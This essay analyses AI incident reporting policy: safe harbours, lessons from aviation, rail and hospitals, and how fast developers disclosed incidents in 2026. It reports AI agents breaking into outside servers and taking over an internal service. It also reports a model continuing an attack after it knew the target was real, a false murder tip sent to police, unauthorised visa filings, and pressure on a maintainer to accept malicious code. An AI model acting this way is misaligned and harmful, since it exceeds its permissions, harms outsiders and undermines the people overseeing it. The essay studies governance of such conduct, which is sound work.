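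Finally, the reports have to reach someone who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies may share about companies' internal use of models, because the federal government would lead the response to any threat to national security. A federal reporting channel may be coming. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents.

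### Which objections survive

The objection about over-reporting is weaker when reports are short. Arnold and Llerena would let developers report periodically instead of filing separately for every minor event, and a regulator could drop categories that were no longer informative. A careful definition of a near miss also weakens the objection. Under Moran's bill, an event that was reasonably likely to cause a serious risk counts if it failed to do so only because of luck or someone else's action. That clause doesn't apply if the developer's own safeguards prevented the risk.

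But the number of reports also depends on how a regulator counts. When about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate, that could have counted as one incident or 1,200. A rule would have to group such events sensibly, and the office receiving the reports would need staff who can interpret them. Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the choices California has yet to settle. The risk of over-reporting is therefore a reason to draft the rule carefully and hire enough qualified staff, but only a weak argument against the duty itself.

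The cost objection is stronger than the price of filing a short notice suggests. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals would push costs onto smaller developers and could protect established ones with a regulatory "moat". He was referring to monitoring and security during development, which OpenAI itself says have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A reporting duty alone would cost much less, but without monitoring it would give developers an incentive not to look for incidents.

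Arnold and Llerena argue that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company gains by doing a poor one or none. They propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise reports, so that a diligent developer doesn't suffer for what it finds. This would reduce the incentive to avoid looking for problems, but developers would still have to pay for monitoring. Legislators can spare small firms this expense by covering only the largest developers, but they would then receive no reports from the rest.

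Confidentiality is the hardest objection to resolve. A law can keep reports out of public records and protect trade secrets, but rival developers can't learn from reports they don't see, which weakens the argument about shared lessons. California went further during the drafting of SB 53. The bill would originally have required companies to publish regular risk assessments of models in internal use, but Wiener told legislators that the amended version would have companies send these confidentially to the state, according to CalMatters' transcript.

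Publication also allows public discussion by outside experts, which a regulator can't easily replace. Arnold and Llerena note that such experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, worked out many of the right questions about the Hugging Face breach by discussing it in public. Arnold and Llerena would let the government warn vulnerable companies and publish information where appropriate. Removing the developer's name won't always hide its identity, since there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess. A regulator could reasonably publish the cause and the fix while withholding credentials and technical secrets, but some developers would still find the cause embarrassing.

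Confidentiality also does not determine how the agency itself may use a report. A developer may trust the agency to keep its report from competitors but still worry that the agency will use it to bring a case against the developer.

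## The case for protecting developers who report, and the evidence from other industries

A developer that expects its report to become evidence against it can protect itself by reporting less or by keeping fewer written records. Supporters of the third position want to remove that incentive. They would require reports of serious events, invite reports of lesser ones, and limit how anyone can use a report against the company that filed it.

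As Hoefer describes them, the federal practices of October 2026 ask a developer to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what its agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for much the same documents, and this is the conflict the practices are trying to resolve. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Both the authorities and the company's own engineers would then lose information.

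Supporters disagree about whether reports of near misses should be compulsory. GovAI would require them and pilot safe harbours alongside. The Frontier Model Forum would reserve formal reports for precisely defined incidents and leave near misses to voluntary channels, because companies share less when they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. In March 2024, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports, and a channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. An independent outside body would receive the reports.

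### What a safe harbour can protect

"Safe harbour" can mean several different protections. Suppose a developer tells an authority that one of its agents has entered a stranger's server. The law could keep the report confidential. It could stop regulators and courts from using the report as evidence, while leaving them free to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could waive the fine for whatever rule the developer broke. It could even shield the developer from a claim by the server's owner.

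These protections differ greatly in how much they burden other people. Confidentiality does the server's owner little harm, provided that the developer still notifies the owner. Immunity from the owner's claim would have left Hugging Face to bear its losses from a test that OpenAI chose to run. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a milder protection against liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which appears to cover the act of reporting but not the incident itself. The paper also proposes legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

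A legislature also has to choose who receives the reports and what they are for. Wei and Heim studied how nine US industries handle this: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems in terms of seven choices. They call NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard among voluntary systems run by a body other than the regulator.

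| Choice | Options | NASA's aviation system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger had developed | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss, or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
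| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts to those who can fix the hazard, and a public database without names |

The choice of goal constrains most other design choices. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue learning and accountability together, because the two call for opposite designs. If a regulator fines companies for mistakes they volunteer, they will soon stop reporting them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems. In the industries they examined, regulators usually run the compulsory system, which mostly covers severe harm, while agencies with no power to punish tend to run the voluntary one. Regulators can also have a reason not to ask for reports, since a long list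 of incidents may reflect badly on them.

The second system matters because near misses are much more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Both systems need clear definitions. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, the companies denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

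Wei and Heim don't conclude that the AI industry should copy any of the nine industries. They don't weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they leave out security incidents in which outsiders attack an AI system.

### How the aviation system works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had told its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

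The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and handed it to NASA within a year. The FAA recognised that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA an account of what happened. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and one of them may call the pilot for details. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of filing, then destroys the original report and keeps only a version without names.

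The pilot gets two protections. The FAA will not use the report in enforcement, with certain exceptions. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* quotes:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
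- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Accidents go through a separate channel, so a pilot can't escape a penalty for one by reporting it to NASA. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, CFI Notebook's guide for flight instructors, explains that operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents. The NTSB investigates them but has no regulatory authority.

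NASA has no power to correct hazards, so it sends alerts to organisations that can. By April 2026 it had sent more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X that crews might not see clearly in bad weather.

### Does protection bring more reports?

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and now generally gets more than 10,000. This growth is weaker evidence for protection than it looks, because the system has been confidential and non-punitive from the start, so much of the increase must have another cause, such as more flights or easier online filing. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded aircraft, according to NASA (2021). SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*,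 an entry in an aviation safety reference site, warns against basing statistical claims on report counts alone.

Countries that changed their protections for people who report provide better evidence. In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports. By 1998 the authority was receiving half as many as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors. In 2001, parliament voted unanimously to make it illegal to fail to report, ban the authorities from disclosing reports, and stop prosecutors from bringing a case against a person based on that person's own report. Flight safety reports then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003).

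If the authority measured the rise from the 1998 level, a 75% increase would have brought reports back to only about 88% of the 1996 figure. The law also introduced the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell from the rise how much each contributed. The earlier fall is clearer evidence, because confidentiality was the main thing that had changed. Denmark's reports go to the regulator itself, which suggests that an independent recipient is not essential if the law strictly limits what the recipient may do.

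Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports fell by half, Moxon wrote for FlightGlobal. The prospect of prosecution evidently deterred controllers from reporting, even though the court imposed no punishment.

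The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen write that systems that moved to confidentiality all had a huge increase in reports, and that reports dropped sharply or stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had made them. This is fairly strong evidence about the number of reports but weaker evidence about their candour, because a count doesn't show how frank the reports are. The nearest thing to direct evidence on legal risk is a survey of physicians' stated intentions, cited by Wei and Heim. In it, 72% said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law protected reports from discovery, the process by which a litigant obtains an opponent's documents.

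None of these figures gives the share of all incidents that people report. Measuring that share requires finding the incidents independently, as the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did for hospitals. In 2012 HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Another 61% were events that staff had not considered reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported in these cases.

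A later review looked at patients who left hospital in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the inspector general asked about 266 harm events. Hospitals had captured about 35% of them and missed 49%, while the other 16% were unclear. This does not show a rise from 14%, because the later review also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other kinds of surveillance.

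Fear of punishment probably explains only part of this gap. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, and some hospitals required disclosure only after serious injury or death. A safe harbour would not lead people to report events they don't recognise as reportable. OpenAI's on-call staff were in roughly that position when the alert came on 27 June.

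The review also checked whether hospitals had reported the events they captured to any outside body. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events, and that hospitals had reported 5 of those (a third). They had voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 (about 9%). The numbers are small, and the events that had to be reported were presumably more serious, but the findings give little support to relying on voluntary reporting or to assuming that hospitals will obey a reporting law.

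### Does it bring fewer accidents?

More reports are useful only if someone acts on them, and there is much less evidence that they improve safety. NASA concedes that the accidents its system has prevented "are unknowable". Its reports did help to bring about changes such as the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. These changes probably made flying safer, but nobody can observe how safe American aviation would have been without the reporting system.

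Figures from Denmark suggest that incident reports can help improve aviation safety. The country's aviation authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002 after reports drew its attention to runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Christensen shows that recorded incursions among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Because these counts come from the reporting system, the rise in 2003 may reflect better reporting. The later fall could in principle reflect worse reporting, although the total number of reports stayed at around 3,700 a year.

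Railways provide a better test, because derailments come to light whether or not an employee reports a close call. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail regulator, funds a confidential system modelled on the aviation one. Employees report close calls to NASA, which removes their names. A team drawn from labour, management and the regulator then looks for causes and proposes corrections. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four pilot sites and found fewer derailments at three. At one site, derailments involving human factors fell by 41%. At another, derailments fell by 30% in periods when employees used the system heavily.

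A later and broader evaluation was less encouraging. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found that participating railroads had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time, and the comparison could not account for other safety measures. The pilots may have worked because they received unusual attention. The kinds of corrections railroads made may also help explain the weaker result. Of 232 corrective actions, 43.5% were administrative or organisational, such as changes to procedures, 27.2% were symbolic, such as signs and other visual indicators, and only 15.5% were engineering changes. Most of the railroads had no formal way to track whether they had carried out a correction or whether it had worked.

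Hospitals had the same difficulty. They investigated few of the harm events they captured, and even fewer led to improvements, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

A safe harbour for developers who report might lose some of the benefit of reporting if it removes the threat of enforcement. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that made companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general, who can take them to court. Consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some of those laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Companies may have taken more care because they would have to report their failures to an enforcer.

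The evidence therefore supports protection as a way to get reports, particularly of minor events that would otherwise go unrecorded. The evidence that protection reduces accidents is weak, and for severe harm at least some evidence favours a plain, enforced duty to report.

### What carries over to AI

The aviation and rail systems protect individuals, such as a pilot who fears losing a licence or a train conductor who fears a disciplinary hearing after reporting a mistake. A safe harbour for AI developers would protect companies, which decide whether to report after taking legal advice and considering their investors. The Danish and Dutch figures are considerable evidence of how people respond to the threat of exposure, but only indirect evidence of how a company's board would.

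Protected reporting has a poorer record where organisations decide whether to take part. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 US railroads had joined the confidential system by 2022, and that some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The Federal Railroad Administration is still trying to extend the system, and its *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a pilot at one of the country's largest railroads. Protection alone evidently does not persuade most companies to take part. This favours GovAI's combination of compulsory reporting and protection over a purely voluntary scheme, and Denmark is a precedent for applying that combination to minor events.

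The small number of developers also makes confidentiality harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, and Multer and colleagues found that confidentiality was already a weakness at smaller railroads. An AI developer would therefore have to rely mainly on legal limits on the use of its report for protection. But an authority dealing with five companies could discuss every serious report with the engineers involved, which NASA could hardly do with 10,000 reports a month.

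Wei and Heim also doubt that rivals will cooperate as airlines have. AI developers have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data, and they have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. But in March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for safety and security. The forum designed the arrangement to comply with competition law and reports that it has led to concrete improvements, though its brief gives no examples.

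The agreement does not seem to have helped much with the incidents of 2026, since other developers looked for similar events only after OpenAI's public disclosure. But a company can't warn others about a problem it hasn't recognised, and the three subjects fit attacks on a model better than misbehaviour by a developer's own agents.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. Wei and Heim point out that the field has not settled on methods for investigating incidents or a common way to classify them, so an official who received a candid report might not know what to do with it. NIST may be the closest equivalent to NASA, because it sets standards and does not punish developers. According to Hoefer, the October practices create channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. But the practices are only guidance, so they can't stop a court or another regulator from using what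 a developer sends.

### Can protection become impunity?

The obvious objection to protecting developers who report is that a company could break into someone's systems and avoid penalties by filing a report. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, treats liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor" as the framework's backstop. Protection could also weaken prevention, because a developer has less reason to spend money on preventing the next incident if reporting makes incidents less expensive. Wei and Heim add that the FAA's voluntary programmes rely on a highly collaborative relationship with industry, and that a similar relationship in AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

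A safe harbour can be limited. The FAA's waiver, for example, covers only the FAA's own penalties and still allows a finding that the pilot broke the rules. If a similar waiver had been open to OpenAI in July 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as the equivalent of an accident and been excluded, because it harmed an outsider. The agents' takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July, would have been a better candidate. With a ten-day deadline, OpenAI would have had until 15 July to report it. The deadline for reporting the activity that one of its teams saw in late May would have passed in early June.

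Under those rules, OpenAI would have had a reason to report the internal incident early but no protection for the break-in, which seems reasonable. Reporting would still have depended on someone at the company recognising that the takeover was worth reporting. It would also have depended on staying silent being worse for the company than reporting, given the penalties for concealment and the chance of discovery.

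The five-year condition would need changing, because a developer running thousands of agents might use up its protection within weeks, while a pilot may go a whole career without a violation. A legislator could instead withdraw protection when an incident recurs from a cause the developer had already reported and promised to fix. This would also partly address the worry about carelessness, because a company could not keep reporting the same failure and stay protected.

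If the law protected only the report itself, victims could still sue and regulators could still prove a violation from other evidence. But courts could also still obtain the developer's logs, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping fewer of them. GovAI's recommended safe harbour therefore needs to be paired with its recommendation that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

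## What developers disclosed in 2026, and how late

The voluntary position depends on the claim that developers disclose their incidents even when no law requires it. The Hugging Face incident hardly tests this claim, because the victim had gone public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Eight other incidents from 2026 are a better test. In at least three of them, the affected party had noticed nothing, and the developer could probably have kept quiet.

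Dates for the Medicare portal are in Australian time, and a dash marks a date missing from the accounts discussed below.

| What happened | When it occurred | When the developer detected it | When the affected party was notified | When an authority was told | Who made it public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents filled a German-language wiki with posts | — | Weeks before publication, according to Reuters | — | No report to the AI Office | Outside researchers, 4 September |
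| OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry (how far they went is disputed) | May | — | — | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | Outside researchers, 11 September |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September, by the affected agency | Australia's government, 24 September |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | End of July, when an outside tester told Google | — | — | *The Wall Street Journal*, by 18 September |
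| Anthropic's Claude entered three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached by 30 July) | — | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude filed 20 visa applications | May and August | — | Anthropic told the US government, date not given | The affected party is an authority | Anthropic, 9 October |
| Claude sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Early October | The affected party is an authority | Anthropic, 9 October |
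| Agents under test by a UK government body targeted people and projects on GitHub | 25 to 28 July | The government body found it on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August | GitHub, before publication | The body that found it is an authority | The government body, 4 August |

### The incidents that outsiders made public

It is unclear how long OpenAI had kept quiet about the German wiki before researchers published on 4 September. If Reuters is right that the company's leaders had known for weeks, this is the clearest case in the table of a developer knowing about an incident and publishing nothing until outsiders did.

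A week later, other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, they found that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw, among other things. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. OpenAI had little to disclose if its account is right, but if the researchers are right, between 103 and 133 days passed before anyone outside the company heard of the incident.

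A European Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office had received no formal report on RubyGems. OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident either. Earlier in September, the Commission had publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. Since OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in, Euractiv infers that the company may be reading its duty under EU law narrowly rather than ignoring it.

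Google's case is less ambiguous because Google undoubtedly knew about the incident. In May, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for several developers, was running an exercise with Gemini models when they got onto the open web and broke into three companies' servers. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the break-ins to a badly configured test and reports that Gemini took no information. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and thought they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them in September, and Fischer and Presta write that it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

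Irregular regards the Gemini break-ins as part of a single problem that also affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it told all four developers in late July. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the 2026 record offers, because the tester and the fault were the same and the developers were notified at nearly the same time. Anthropic published on 30 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published six days later, on 4 August, explaining that one of its models had broken into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Google took about seven weeks and disclosed only after a newspaper became involved.

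The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was already in the middle of the Hugging Face affair, so one more admission did it little further harm, and Anthropic had just named Irregular in public. Google had no such pressure. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google was by then one of the only laboratories that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. Under the unravelling argument, outsiders should have become suspicious of Google as its rivals published. If they did, their suspicion had no visible effect on Google before the newspaper contacted it.

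Anthropic's and Irregular's accounts also differ on who told whom. Anthropic says that neither company knew of the fault until Anthropic's own review found it, and that it notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it informed several developers, including Anthropic. Both accounts can be true if Irregular, once alerted, checked its other tests and wrote to every client. If Anthropic has the order right, Google learned in late July about something its model had done in May because Anthropic, a competitor, had reviewed its own logs.

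### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending in Australia. The agent ran without the safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

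The agent accessed the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" begun because of Hugging Face. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the access. At most 54 of those days passed before OpenAI found the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. News reports such as Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) give 84 days because they use the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email.

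OpenAI says it waited those 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already complained that it took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

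Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check it once a day, so nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw nine days after the email arrived. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI would publish before ministers were ready.

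Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server, but Novaknown pointed out in September that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. The tabled documents settle at least part of the dispute. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had been able to "create and read back a small test file on the server". OpenAI had therefore given the agency this detail two weeks before the public argument about it, but left it out of its published account. The omission is a reason not to treat a developer's public account as complete, though it was hardly concealment, since the agency had been told. Both sides agree that there is no evidence the agent reached patients' records.

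### Anthropic's two rounds of disclosure

Anthropic's first disclosure was the fastest by any developer in the table. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started reviewing its test transcripts on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. By Friday it had found that Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and wrote to all three organisations on Monday, then published three days later. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

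Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing facts with no complaint or press inquiry to answer, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for voluntary reporting. It had not yet reached the third organisation when it published, so that victim may have been able to read about the break-in before Anthropic told it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger review later put the total at four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and that Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

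Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure in what the model was disposed to do). Claude's instructions had wrongly stated that it had no internet access, so it mistook real systems for part of the exercise. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to the company's operational security and also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Much of the evidence for this second explanation was already in the July post, which described one model continuing its attack after recognising that the target was real, so the revision seems to have been largely a change of judgement. A developer that discloses an incident first also gives the first account of its cause, and in this case that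 account was more favourable to the company than the later one.

The second round of disclosures came on 9 October. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, had been trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it found a police appeal for information about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip written as if from someone who might have seen a person "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays the company's explanation that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police department said that its system had flagged the tip as spam and that nobody had passed it on for investigation.

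Anthropic's model sent the fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). If Anthropic's dates are right, it took 72 days to find the tip and at most 11 more to tell the police. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes their complaint as being about two months taken to report it, but most of the delay would have been in detection. Anthropic would still be at fault, though in a different part of the company, because the logs were its own.

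The visa applications show how slow detection can allow an incident to recur. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude filed one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had begun reviewing transcripts before the August applications, but that review covered cybersecurity tests, not tasks such as filling in forms. If the company had caught the May application, it could probably have prevented the rest. The US government had not processed any of the 20 when Anthropic discovered them.

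The October report also described Claude exploiting flaws on outside servers and bypassing restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. As in July, no outsider appears to have prompted the disclosure.

### An incident that a government found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed the remaining incident, which happened during its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by pressuring its human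 maintainer, who refused.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all of it within about an hour. AISI told GitHub before publishing and, with GitHub's help, notified the users the agents had contacted. It told OpenAI on 3 August and the public on 4 August.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the incident was not an escape, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The incident neither supports nor weakens the case for voluntary reporting, because neither developer ran the test or had the chance to disclose before AISI told them. It is still a useful measure of how quickly incidents can be detected. AISI admitted that it had no monitoring built to watch the exercise live, yet general security monitoring caught the activity within three days, while the developers took between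 seven weeks and nearly four months to find their own incidents.

### Slow detection and slow notification

The next table gives the intervals for the five incidents with enough dates to compute them. Where an account gives only a month, the interval is shown as a range, calculated from the first and last days of that month.

| Incident | From occurrence to detection | From detection to notification | From detection to publication |
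| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| False tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | At most 11 days | 11 days |
| Three companies (Google) | About 2 to 3 months | — | About 7 weeks |
| GitHub activity (AISI) | At most 3 days | At most 7 days | 7 days |

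Most of the delay before the victim heard came before the developers detected the incident. Public criticism has mostly focused on the delay after detection, perhaps because a company that knows and says nothing looks worse than one that hasn't looked. Hoefer thinks there were at least three separate delays in the Philadelphia episode, and that a rule limiting only one would leave the others without a limit.

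If the law had required these developers to notify victims within 72 hours of detection, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The Philadelphia police would have heard at most eight days sooner. The three organisations that Claude entered would have gained nothing, because Anthropic took only a weekend to notify them. A deadline works well against delays like OpenAI's and Google's but does very little about other kinds.

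If each developer had found its incident within a week, the police would have gained 65 days. The effect in OpenAI's case could have been larger, because the company would have known by 26 June that one of its agents had entered an outside system without permission, 12 days before other agents got back onto the internet and went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI might not have connected the two incidents, given how it handled its other warnings, but this warning would have been much clearer than those.

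Anthropic's July review suggests that a week was realistic. The company found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look, though the earliest dated from April. Thanks to OpenAI, it already knew what to look for. Anthropic later conceded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. OpenAI had more to search, but its review also found the Medicare incident within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. The obstacle seems to have been that nobody had made reading the logs routine.

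Slow detection calls for live monitoring, prompt review of logs, and contracts that make outside testers do the same. To speed up notification, developers need a deadline, a rule that a first notice may be incomplete, and an address, supplied by governments, where somebody will read it. OpenAI's wish for a complete account looks like a weak reason for waiting, because Anthropic, AISI and, in the case of the Irregular tests, OpenAI itself all published within about a week of learning the facts and made clear that investigations were continuing.

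Detection in 2026 was also less independent than it appears in the table. Hugging Face caught an intruder, and OpenAI's announcement followed. That prompted Anthropic to conduct a review. By Anthropic's account, its review alerted Irregular, which told OpenAI and Google. OpenAI found the Medicare portal incident through its own retrospective review. At least three of the eight incidents therefore came to a developer's attention because one victim had good security staff. A supporter of voluntary disclosure can fairly say that a single honest publication prompted several others. An opponent can answer that break-ins dating back to April were already in the records of three companies or their tester, and that nobody had looked for them until then.

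### Two wider counts

Eight incidents are a small sample, so studies with more cases are useful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the eight promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had made public. The average score was a little over half of the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the promise to secure model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

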